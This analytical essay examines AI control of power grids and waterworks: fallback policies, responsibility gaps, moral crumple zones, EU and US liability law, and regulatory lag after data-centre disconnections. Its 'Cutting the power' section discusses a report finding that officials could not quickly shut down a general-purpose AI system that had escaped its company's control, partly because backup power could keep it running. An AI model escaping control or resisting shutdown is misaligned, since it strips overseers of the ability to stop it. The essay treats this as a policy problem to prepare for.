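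Designers can also overstate how well human backup works. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) tests AI control of pumps with a fallback policy that stands in for operators who would intervene at critical tank levels. The policy is given exact future water demand, to reflect operators' experience of daily patterns. Experienced operators can be expected to forecast demand well on an ordinary day, but a burst pipe or a large fire would surprise them.

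Staff numbers matter as much as skill. If AI lets one person supervise ten pumping stations, a fault in the shared software could require ten people at once.

### Cutting the power

Cutting off an AI system's electricity may not work as a backup control. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report published in October, that US federal and state officials could not do this quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved did not cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and a data centre's own backup power could keep the system running even after its outside supply was cut. The report adds that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

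The finding concerns a general-purpose AI system that had escaped its company's control, which is a different problem from a faulty grid controller. But it still means that an operating company shouldn't count on the government as its last backup. Cutting the power to an AI system that runs a waterworks could also stop the pumps. The company needs its own way to remove the AI system while the service continues, and its staff need to have tried it.

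### Do people decide when they set the limits?

Tesla and Fluence argued that people still make the decisions when they choose the strategy and limits of bidding software. Runtime assurance best supports that claim. Unlike an operator responding to an alarm at night, the engineers who choose a tank's limits and backup have months to think, can consult colleagues and can show a regulator their calculations before anything goes wrong. Grosvenor and colleagues accept that AI may find a safe action faster than a person, but insist that "it must never decide what counts as safe".

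The hardest objection to answer is that people can set limits only for situations they have imagined, while an operator can notice when conditions are unusual. If a wildfire were approaching the town, an operator might let the tank rise past 9 metres, accepting some damage to have more water for the firefighters. The monitor would still close the inlet, even though nobody had considered a wildfire when choosing the limit. Even with time to think, people can choose a poor limit, as Spain's upper voltage limit showed in 2025.

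This objection is weak for decisions that take less than a second, because the only alternative to a rule set in advance is no protection. It is much stronger for slow decisions, where a person could have noticed a problem but the company removed that person to save money. In those cases, there should be both preset limits and an operator who can override them, just as a pilot can depart from flight rules in an emergency.

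The claim also depends on how much the outcomes within the limits differ. Any level between 5 and 9 metres is acceptable in the tank, so the people who chose those limits decided almost everything that matters. But if people allowed an AI system to disconnect up to 500 megawatts of customers in an emergency, the system would still choose whether to cut power to a factory or to a district with a hospital.

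The people who set an AI's limits have made the important decision in advance if they would accept the worst outcomes those limits permit. A regulator could test this by showing them those outcomes. If they would reject any, or can't work out what the outcomes are, the limits are too loose.

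## Who is responsible when no person made the decision

When a licensed operator cuts power to part of a city, investigators know who made the decision. The operator can explain it and may lose a certificate over it. The operating company usually pays for any damage, because employers are generally liable for their staff's mistakes, but a lawyer can still trace the harm to the operator's decision. When an AI system cuts the power, deciding, answering for the decision and paying for the harm may fall to different people, or to nobody.

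### An AI dispatcher and a hospital

Suppose a transmission line fails one January evening and leaves a grid 300 megawatts short. The operating company lets an AI dispatcher disconnect up to 500 megawatts of demand in an emergency, and the dispatcher chooses to disconnect District 14. A message gives the duty officer four seconds to object. She does not object, so the district loses power and the rest of the grid keeps running. The backup generator at a hospital in the district fails to start, and a patient dies.

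The officer might have needed 2 seconds to read the message, 10 to find out that the district had a hospital, 15 to find an alternative and 1 to press the button. That is 28 seconds, and she had 4. She could have objected without checking, but with no other district ready to disconnect, the whole region might have lost power, including the hospital. She did not meaningfully make the decision, although the log shows that she had a chance to stop it.

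Other people had far more time, but none of them chose District 14.

| Person | Time available | What they controlled | What they could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's engineer | Months | Training and testing | How often the system cut off critical buildings in tests |
| Company's engineer | Months | Which districts the system could disconnect | Where the hospitals were |
| Executive | Weeks | Whether to use the system | The test results |
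| Duty officer | 4 seconds | An objection | A district number and a load |

People can also deserve compensation when nobody is to blame. If an inquiry found that every alternative would have killed more people, nobody would deserve blame for the choice. The patient's family could still have a fair claim to compensation, because they suffered a loss so that everyone else's power could stay on.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

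Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility, under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary product, who is responsible depends on how the product is expected to behave. If a candle burns normally and sets a house on fire, the person using it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

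Responsibility cannot be divided this way when a machine keeps learning, because its behaviour is not fixed. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building ordered this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias adds that some machines, such as the computer controlling a nuclear power plant, work too fast for people to supervise in real time. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

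Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they do not control what it learns later. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose its target. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that armies should not use the weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

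That conclusion does not transfer easily to a power grid, because people accept public services that occasionally kill someone through nobody's fault. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a similar argument by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that a bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They argue that society may accept such failures from AI if engineers have made them as rare as is technically feasible and have limited the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the hard question of what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also doubt that engineers alone should set the acceptable level of risk.

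A stronger reply is that people are responsible for deciding to use a system they cannot predict. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. His argument also depends on the claim that simpler machines cannot do the work, but in load shedding, relays have disconnected customers by fixed rules for decades. A company that replaces those relays with a learned system has accepted less predictable behaviour in exchange for some benefit, and it can be held responsible for that choice.

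Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This "blank check" would at least establish who must resign. But a volunteer who could not have prevented a death is not at fault for it, so the arrangement is more like insurance than a way of assigning blame.

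In the hospital case, the gap is narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. If the company never told the system where the hospitals were, its engineers were careless and there is no gap. A gap requires more unusual facts. Suppose the company had barred the system from cutting the hospital's supply line, but that morning a crew moved the hospital to another line and recorded the change correctly. The system had handled thousands of such changes in tests but misread this one. Everyone took reasonable care, so nobody is to blame, as with the bridge.

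Strict liability would still get the family paid. Under this legal rule, a company must compensate people for harm even if nobody was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that settling who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next death. They distinguish a lack of anyone to blame from three other gaps, all of which could arise here:

- The people who use the system may be unable to explain its choice to one another.
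- Public bodies may be unable to explain it to citizens.
- Engineers and managers may not recognise, or may fail to carry out, their duty to prevent harm.

Compensation does not close any of these gaps. If an insurer pays the family and the company's premium barely changes, the company has little financial reason to find out why the system misread the record.

### The moral crumple zone

The public may blame somebody even when the philosophical case for doing so is weak. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's evidence comes mainly from three accidents.

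At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

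Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Airbus knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors on this model, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish finds a deeper cause in the certification rules, which treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so that if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

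In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to recognise. The car's built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver had been streaming a television show, so there was some basis for blaming her. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

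Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. The accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry had established that the manufacturer was at fault, and the operators had had no way to see the malfunction. Elish therefore expects operators to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

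Elish's three chosen accidents cannot show how often this happens, and she says she is studying American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Operators also made real mistakes in all three. But the hospital case meets both of her conditions, because a blackout is immediately public and the log seems to show that the officer consented. If the officer cannot use the four seconds, the company should remove the button and record the disconnection as its own act.

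### Penalties on companies and named managers

North American grid standards apply to the companies on NERC's register, so the company pays the penalty for a breach, whichever employee or program caused it. In 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light switched off protective equipment while examining a faulty switch, and about a million customers lost power. The company agreed to pay $25 million. A company would also be responsible for an AI system's mistake, as Knight Capital was for its faulty trading program.

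But a penalty requires a breach. If the AI dispatcher kept the grid within every standard, the company faces no penalty, even though a patient died. Penalty money also does not go to victims.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, lets regulators hold a named manager responsible as well as the bank. Regulators approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out the manager's responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can punish the manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

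Regulators have already used the regime against a manager over a software failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready. He did not write the software, but he had months to demand better evidence.

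A similar regime for grids would let a regulator question the executive who approved the AI dispatcher about what the company had done to protect hospitals. Unlike the duty officer, that executive had the time and authority to act. The regime might also encourage executives to collect paperwork that proves diligence without making the system safer.

AI developers have begun to divide responsibility internally. Providers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must decide who oversees the most serious risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This requirement applies to the developer of a large model, but not to a grid company that uses it.

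### Who pays the victims

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It now expressly covers software, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.

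The preamble also addresses Matthias's problem. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. When a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either point if the victim shows it is likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty or missing updates while they control the software.

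In the hospital case, the family could sue the dispatcher's supplier, but they would need to prove that the system was defective. The supplier would reply that the system did its job by saving the grid. The grid company would count as a manufacturer only if it had developed the system or changed it substantially. The directive would not help a factory that lost a day's production. It compensates only individuals, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it covers harm to people but not lost money.

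Member states have to write the directive into national law, and not all were ready. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Germany's new law applies from 9 December 2026. The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until a country acts, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive alone to sue a private company.

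A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims sue companies for using AI carelessly. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs claims against a grid company for careless use. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over bringing such rules back.

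Blackout victims often went uncompensated long before AI. After the 1977 New York blackout, a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs sued the utility, Con Edison. The state's highest court rejected his claim in 1985 because the landlord, not the tenant, was the customer for the power on the stairs. A jury in another case had already found Con Edison grossly negligent. In a 2023 case that included claims over the 2021 cold spell, the Texas Supreme Court held that the grid operator ERCOT had sovereign immunity, which protects public bodies from many lawsuits. Strict liability for AI alone would be odd, because a family could recover damages if software cut off a hospital's power but not if a careless operator did.

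### Negligence and the capacity to oversee

Where strict liability does not apply, a victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care. Many American courts and scholars use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

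Suppose the company could have protected every hospital's supply for $200,000. Without that protection, there was a 2% chance of a fatal disconnection over the system's life, and the loss would be $20 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000, twice the cost of the precaution, so the company was negligent. The officer could not have taken any useful precaution in her four seconds.

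Htin argues that courts should therefore examine whether a supervisor had the capacity to oversee the system. Being present is not enough. He would place three duties on companies:

- The company using the AI must give supervisors a task people can perform and train them for the system's failures.
- The developer must show that it followed a recognised safety standard, or a court will presume negligence after an unexplained harm.
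- Both must monitor the system in use and report failures.

The capacity test is sound only if the duty moves to the company when the officer is excused. Otherwise the officer would escape blame because she could do nothing, the company would escape it by pointing out that it had assigned an officer, and the family would be no better off. Giving someone an impossible safety task should count as negligence by the company. A court could use drills as evidence: if none of 50 trained officers stopped a wrong disconnection within four seconds, the company could not claim that anyone was overseeing the system.

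Htin's presumption against developers is weaker because a company can follow a standard on paper and still miss the fault that matters. Knight Capital's compliance staff, for example, had documented the firm's controls.

The law is unsettled. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, early American complaints may allege a duty to ensure meaningful human oversight, but the courts will have to decide whether that duty exists. Scholars disagree on whether negligence is the right standard. A review in Jotwell prefers strict liability for the near term. Htin replies that strict liability would burden innovation and does not suit systems that change after sale. An article in Lawfare favours negligence because it focuses on the people who build and manage AI. For essential services, there is a good case for using both standards. Victims should not have to wait for a court to understand a neural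 network before they are paid, but a finding of negligence can show which precaution the company should have taken.

### What a company can take over

A company can pay all the compensation in place of an individual operator. It has more money, can insure itself, and can already be made to pay for its employees' mistakes. The obstacles are legal limits on its liability, which legislators can change.

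The company can also take over much of the duty to answer if it keeps the system's records and names an executive with real authority over the system. That executive can explain why the company used the system, what the tests found and which limits it set, but may be unable to explain why the system chose District 14. Fines are also a weaker sanction for a company than losing a certificate is for an operator, especially if customers pay the fines through their bills.

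The company can also make part of the decision in advance by having its engineers rank districts and forbid some disconnections altogether. Those rules cannot cover situations nobody foresaw, and four seconds is too little time for the duty officer to decide what to do in them.

The company cannot take over the operator's ability to refuse its orders. In an emergency, the owner of a US reactor may depart from the plant's licence conditions, but only if a licensed senior operator approves. That operator could lose a personal licence, and so has a reason to resist an employer who wants to take a risk. An executive who answers for both safety and profit is a poor substitute for that operator, and software that the company configures cannot serve as one. Decisions that take less than a second leave no time for a person to refuse, so the refusal has to come earlier. A licensed engineer with the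 power to block approval of the AI dispatcher could have asked about the hospital months before the line failed.

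## How quickly regulators change the rules

Few companies would let an engineer block an AI dispatcher unless a rule required it. Rule-making lag, the time from the event that reveals a danger to the date a binding rule against it applies, often lasts years.

A rule that takes years to write can still work instantly once it is in force. American share markets introduced price bands almost three years after the Flash Crash, and those bands now work instantly. Regulators therefore need to keep up with changes in the danger, but they don't need to be as fast as the machines they regulate. A power line overheats at much the same current as it did 30 years ago, so a limit on current still works even if it took years to agree. Delay does harm when the danger grows while officials are writing the rule, or when the technology changes so much that the rule no longer fits.

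### From accident to rule

The last column of the table runs to the rule that regulators meant to last, even where a stopgap already bound companies.

| Event | First measure | Lasting rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen collision, 1 July 2002 | Investigators' recommendation, October 2002 | International procedures on obeying TCAS, November 2003 | 1 year 5 months |
| North American blackout, 14 August 2003 | NERC's request for checks by grid companies, October 2003 | Mandatory grid standards, June 2007 | 3 years 10 months |
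| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | Five-minute halts in single shares, June 2010 | Price bands, April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| First 737 MAX crash, 29 October 2018 | FAA emergency directive, 7 November 2018 | Redesign of MCAS, November 2020 | 2 years 1 month |
| EU AI Act, proposed 21 April 2021 | None | High-risk duties for infrastructure, 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months from the proposal |

Regulators acted fastest where they already had power over the companies concerned. The FAA can order airlines to change a procedure, and it did so nine days after the Lion Air crash. The SEC took five weeks after the 2010 flash crash to approve new trading halts on exchanges it already supervised. NERC had no such power when the 2003 blackout happened, because its grid standards were voluntary. Congress had to pass a law in 2005 before FERC could make them binding, so much of the delay came from creating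 the legal authority.

Regulators can act quickly and still choose the wrong measure. The FAA's emergency directive gave MAX pilots a procedure to follow if the stabiliser moved by itself, but it left MCAS unchanged. The FAA was relying on pilots to diagnose the fault in time, as Boeing had in its safety assessment. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later, while the directive was in force.

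The length of a lag also depends on which event it is counted from. The near miss in Japan in January 2001 had already shown what could happen when a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions. Counted from then, the lag was 34 months instead of 17, and the collision at Überlingen killed 71 people halfway through it. Ending the count in November 2003 also understates the lag, because countries still had to write the international procedures into their own law.

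The AI Act was not a response to an accident, so its figure is not strictly a rule-making lag, but it does show how long a broad law can take. The Commission proposed the Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

### The data centres that disconnected themselves

A recent case from the American power grid shows what takes time when regulators change a rule. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment cut the line off and then tried to restore it three times from each end, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves, but this one was permanent. The voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

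Data centres in the area responded by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of their own demand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that a data centre switches to backup power during a dip to protect its computers and cooling equipment, and many return to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some also count the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it manually. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours.

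The sudden drop in demand raised frequency and voltage. Voltage reached 7% above its nominal value, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. Neither rise was dangerous. But nobody had planned for losing so much demand at once, though grid companies had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station.

A fixed-rule counting scheme, as simple as a protective relay, disconnected the data centres, not an AI system. Some of the computers behind it may have been training AI models, but they did not control the switch. Each owner had a sensible reason to protect its equipment, and the grid's equipment also worked as designed. The problem arose from the interaction between them, because the grid's repeated attempts to restore the line caused the dips that the data centres were counting.

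NERC formed a task force in October 2024 and published its review on 8 January 2025. Only companies registered with NERC must follow its standards, and data centres, as customers of the grid, did not have to register. NERC's staff asked whether large electricity users should have to. On 17 February 2025, about another 1,500 megawatts disconnected in the same area.

*NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) describes how NERC next used its alerts. A Level 1 alert gives information, Level 2 recommends action, and Level 3 lists actions that NERC considers essential. NERC issued a Level 2 alert in September 2025, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for connecting and studying data centres. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, only the third in its history.

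Under the draft alert in NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), a company faces no penalty for not taking even the "essential" actions, but it must acknowledge the alert and report on its progress. NERC had to address the alert to grid companies because it had no authority over the data centres whose settings had caused the problem.

By then NERC had decided to write binding standards, and in March 2026 it had told FERC that it would file the first by the end of the year. On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to carry out that plan. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) says the matter needed "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

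Six days later, a mechanical failure on another line in Northern Virginia caused data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM, which runs the grid there, recorded an overall fall in demand of about 3,800 megawatts, two and a half times the loss in 2024. Its operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when NERC allows 30. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026), a trade magazine article, treated the event as a repeat of one that NERC had already investigated.

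NERC had published its draft standards by late August. They would apply to data centres of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), an engineer's summary for the industry. In April NERC had proposed lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. The standards require owners to supply data for computer models of the grid, communicate with grid operators, and coordinate their protective equipment with the grid's. NERC took comments until 18 September (NERC, 2026), and the standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman expected approval in the first quarter of 2027.

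These first standards don't require a data centre to stay connected through a brief dip, known as riding through it. NERC plans to add that requirement in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM (2026) asked FERC on 16 November to let it impose ride-through requirements from 16 January 2027. New data centres would have to comply before they could connect, and existing ones would get at least a year. Some of the sites that disconnected in July 2024 could keep their old settings until January 2028, three and a half years after the event.

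### Where the time went

NERC's dates divide the lag into four stages.

| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | July 2024 to January 2025 | 6 months |
| Deciding to write a standard | January 2025 to March 2026 | 14 months |
| Drafting, comments and ballots | March to October 2026 | 7 months |
| Filing and expected approval | October 2026 to early 2027 | 3 to 5 months |

Deciding to write the standards took twice as long as writing them. One reason is that NERC first had to consider whether it could regulate data centres, as it had once needed Congress to let it regulate grid companies. Another may be that no blackout had made the standards urgent. When the grid survives an event, regulators have less support for imposing costs on an industry, even if the next event will be larger.

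A similar problem had appeared in August 2016, when a wildfire in California caused faults on power lines and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power disconnected. The inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, had settings that were too sensitive to brief disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar plants in 2019. FERC ordered binding standards for them in 2023, and NERC filed the second of three batches in November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2026). All this work concerned equipment that supplies power, so there was a new delay when the same problem arose with data centres, which consume it.

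Learned systems would probably lengthen the first stage most. NERC's investigators found the counting scheme by talking to data-centre owners, who could describe the setting in a sentence. If a neural network had decided when to disconnect, the owners might not have been able to say what triggered the disconnection, and the six months could easily have become a year or more.

### How fast AI is changing

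AI's physical growth is the easiest part to measure. According to Brinckman, NERC's 2026 figures show about 41,800 megawatts of active data-centre load and another 37,700 expected by the end of 2027. The load would nearly double in about a year and a half, which is shorter than the lag in this case. PJM serves about 10,000 megawatts of large data centres and similar sites, and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030. Every month of delay therefore leaves more equipment to correct.

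AI's abilities have grown faster still. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length would grow about 20-fold during a 30-month lag, so a rule based on what AI could do on the day of an accident could be badly out of date when it took effect.

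However, that comparison overstates the problem for control rooms. A model that can write a large program doesn't control a grid until a company buys it, connects it and trusts it, and nearly all the AI in large grid control rooms is still advisory. The pace of adoption therefore matters more to an infrastructure regulator than the pace of research. But adoption can speed up suddenly when a supplier adds AI to a product that many companies already use, because one software update can reach hundreds of sites overnight.

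### Ways to make rules faster

Emergency alerts take the least time. NERC circulated a draft of its Level 3 alert in early April 2026 and scheduled publication for 4 May, whereas drafting and voting on the standards took seven months. Grid companies had until 3 August to report their response, and the data centres disconnected 12 days before that deadline. An alert works best when the companies that receive it can fix the problem themselves. A binding emergency order has more force, but it can be based on a diagnosis made in a few days, as the 737 MAX shows.

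Rules can also last longer if they state the required result and leave the method to the company. PJM's proposal, for example, requires a data centre to stay connected through specified disturbances, whatever equipment it uses, so the requirement would apply unchanged if the owner replaced the counting scheme with a neural network. The earlier ride-through rules might have reached data centres too if they had covered every large installation on the grid. However, compliance with such rules is hard to check before an accident. Knight Capital's compliance staff believed that the firm had met a requirement for "reasonably designed" controls, and a data centre can have the wrong settings for years before a fault reveals them. Rules of this kind therefore need tests and a regulator with the staff to judge them.

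Standards bodies can draw on engineers a regulator could never afford to employ. They can also save time by reusing text from existing standards, as NERC's drafters did extensively. But the companies that a standard will bind often help to write it, and they have an interest in keeping it narrow. NERC's higher threshold of 50 megawatts would cover about 86% of the expected data-centre load, more than the 80% that Texas's 75-megawatt threshold would cover. Standards bodies can also be slow. In 2023, the European Commission asked European standards bodies to write technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk duties. They missed the 2025 deadline, which was a main reason for postponing the duties.

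In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product under supervision, sometimes with a temporary exemption from a rule. Britain's FCA opened one for finance in 2016, and the energy regulator Ofgem followed in 2017. A sandbox lets officials learn about a technology before they regulate it, but a small trial reveals little about rare failures. If 20 waterworks test an AI controller for six months without an accident, they accumulate 10 years of operation between them. By the rule of three, that supports 95% confidence only that each site will average no more than one accident about every 3.3 years.

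Incident reporting could shorten the lag by alerting regulators to problems earlier. US aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents, within two days if an incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. That definition would probably exclude an event like the one in July 2024, which gave a useful warning but did no lasting harm. Reports also achieve little if nobody has the power to act on them. Before the July 2024 event, NERC had been analysing unexpected losses of this kind since 2022.

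An expiry date lets a regulator act on weak evidence, because the rule lapses unless someone renews it. In June 2010 the SEC approved trading halts as a six-month trial. The price bands that replaced them also began as a trial in 2013, which the SEC extended repeatedly before making the bands permanent in 2019. Trading firms could adjust their software cheaply, but a water company is less likely to buy a backup controller for a rule that may disappear in a year. Officials may also renew a rule out of habit, so an expiry date is useful only if they collect the evidence needed to judge the rule.

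Regulators could use AI themselves, as the FCA plans to do with its "first responder" for market monitoring. AI would help most with detection and paperwork. Lauby reports that NERC received more than 850 comments on a preliminary guideline for large loads. A language model could sort those comments in minutes. But NERC spent more time deciding whether to regulate than reading comments. AI also can't give a regulator legal authority or settle who should bear the cost. If the regulator and the operating company use models from the same supplier, both models may miss the same fault.

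These methods work best together. A regulator could issue an alert when an incident report comes in, follow it within weeks with a temporary requirement that states the required result, and write a lasting standard before that requirement expires. Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (2026) quotes NERC's aim of moving "at the speed of risk". Meeting that aim for data centres would have required a binding temporary rule in early 2025, but nobody then had clear authority to impose one.

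### Guidance, audits and a warning from Carnegie

Some public bodies have started to address AI in infrastructure without waiting for an accident. In April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on a profile that adapts its AI risk management framework to critical infrastructure. NIST can work fairly quickly, and it finished its generative AI profile about nine months after a presidential order requested one. The framework is voluntary, but a legislature can give it legal weight, as Montana's has. A better profile could therefore improve what companies in Montana do without a new statute.

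New York instead audited utilities' use of AI. Auditors can use existing powers to examine what companies are doing now and can find a weakness before it causes harm. But someone with authority over the utilities still has to turn a finding into a requirement.

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make the most urgent case for acting early. They argue that companies are adopting AI in critical infrastructure faster than anyone can manage the risks. They mainly compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, a decision that has left them struggling with cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people who could intervene in real time. They want safeguards now, before it becomes "difficult and prohibitively costly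 to reverse course".

The data-centre case supports Pendleton and colleagues on cost. PJM can require a new site to comply before it connects, but it must give an existing site time to change its equipment. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, said "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system". Pendleton and colleagues are less convincing when they describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, since most of the AI tools operators use today could be switched off without affecting the power supply. If so, that is a reason to act now, while companies can still do without them.

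### The case against early rules

Critics of early regulation argue that officials who act before they understand a technology may require the wrong design. David Collingridge described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society can change a technology easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

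Power grids offer good evidence for the critics. In the 2000s, German rules required small solar systems to disconnect when the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 cycles a second. This was harmless while there were few such systems. As more were installed, engineers realised that thousands of megawatts might disconnect at once, and in 2012 the government ordered changes to more than 300,000 systems. Spain's fixed-ratio rule for reactive power from renewable plants caused similar trouble in 2025.

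Both rules specified how equipment should behave, and both suited a grid with little solar power. An early rule on AI could become outdated in the same way. For instance, a law that required a person to approve every action might keep a safer automatic system out of use for years. Even an otherwise harmless rule can favour large companies, which can more easily pay to comply.

The objection is much weaker against rules that would be useful under almost any design. Whatever kind of AI a grid company installs, a regulator will need to know where it is, what it controls and what it did before an accident, and staff will need a way to remove it without interrupting service. These requirements impose some burden, but they are unlikely to lock in a bad design. NERC's first standards for data centres take roughly this approach, starting with registration and data and leaving ride-through for later.

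That caution also delayed a fix for ride-through, the problem that had started the process. Waiting is worthwhile only while the regulator is still learning something it needs to know. NERC's engineers had reason to study how different data centres behave before choosing exact limits. But they had identified the counting scheme by January 2025, and a temporary rule against disconnecting after three brief dips would have been easy to change later.
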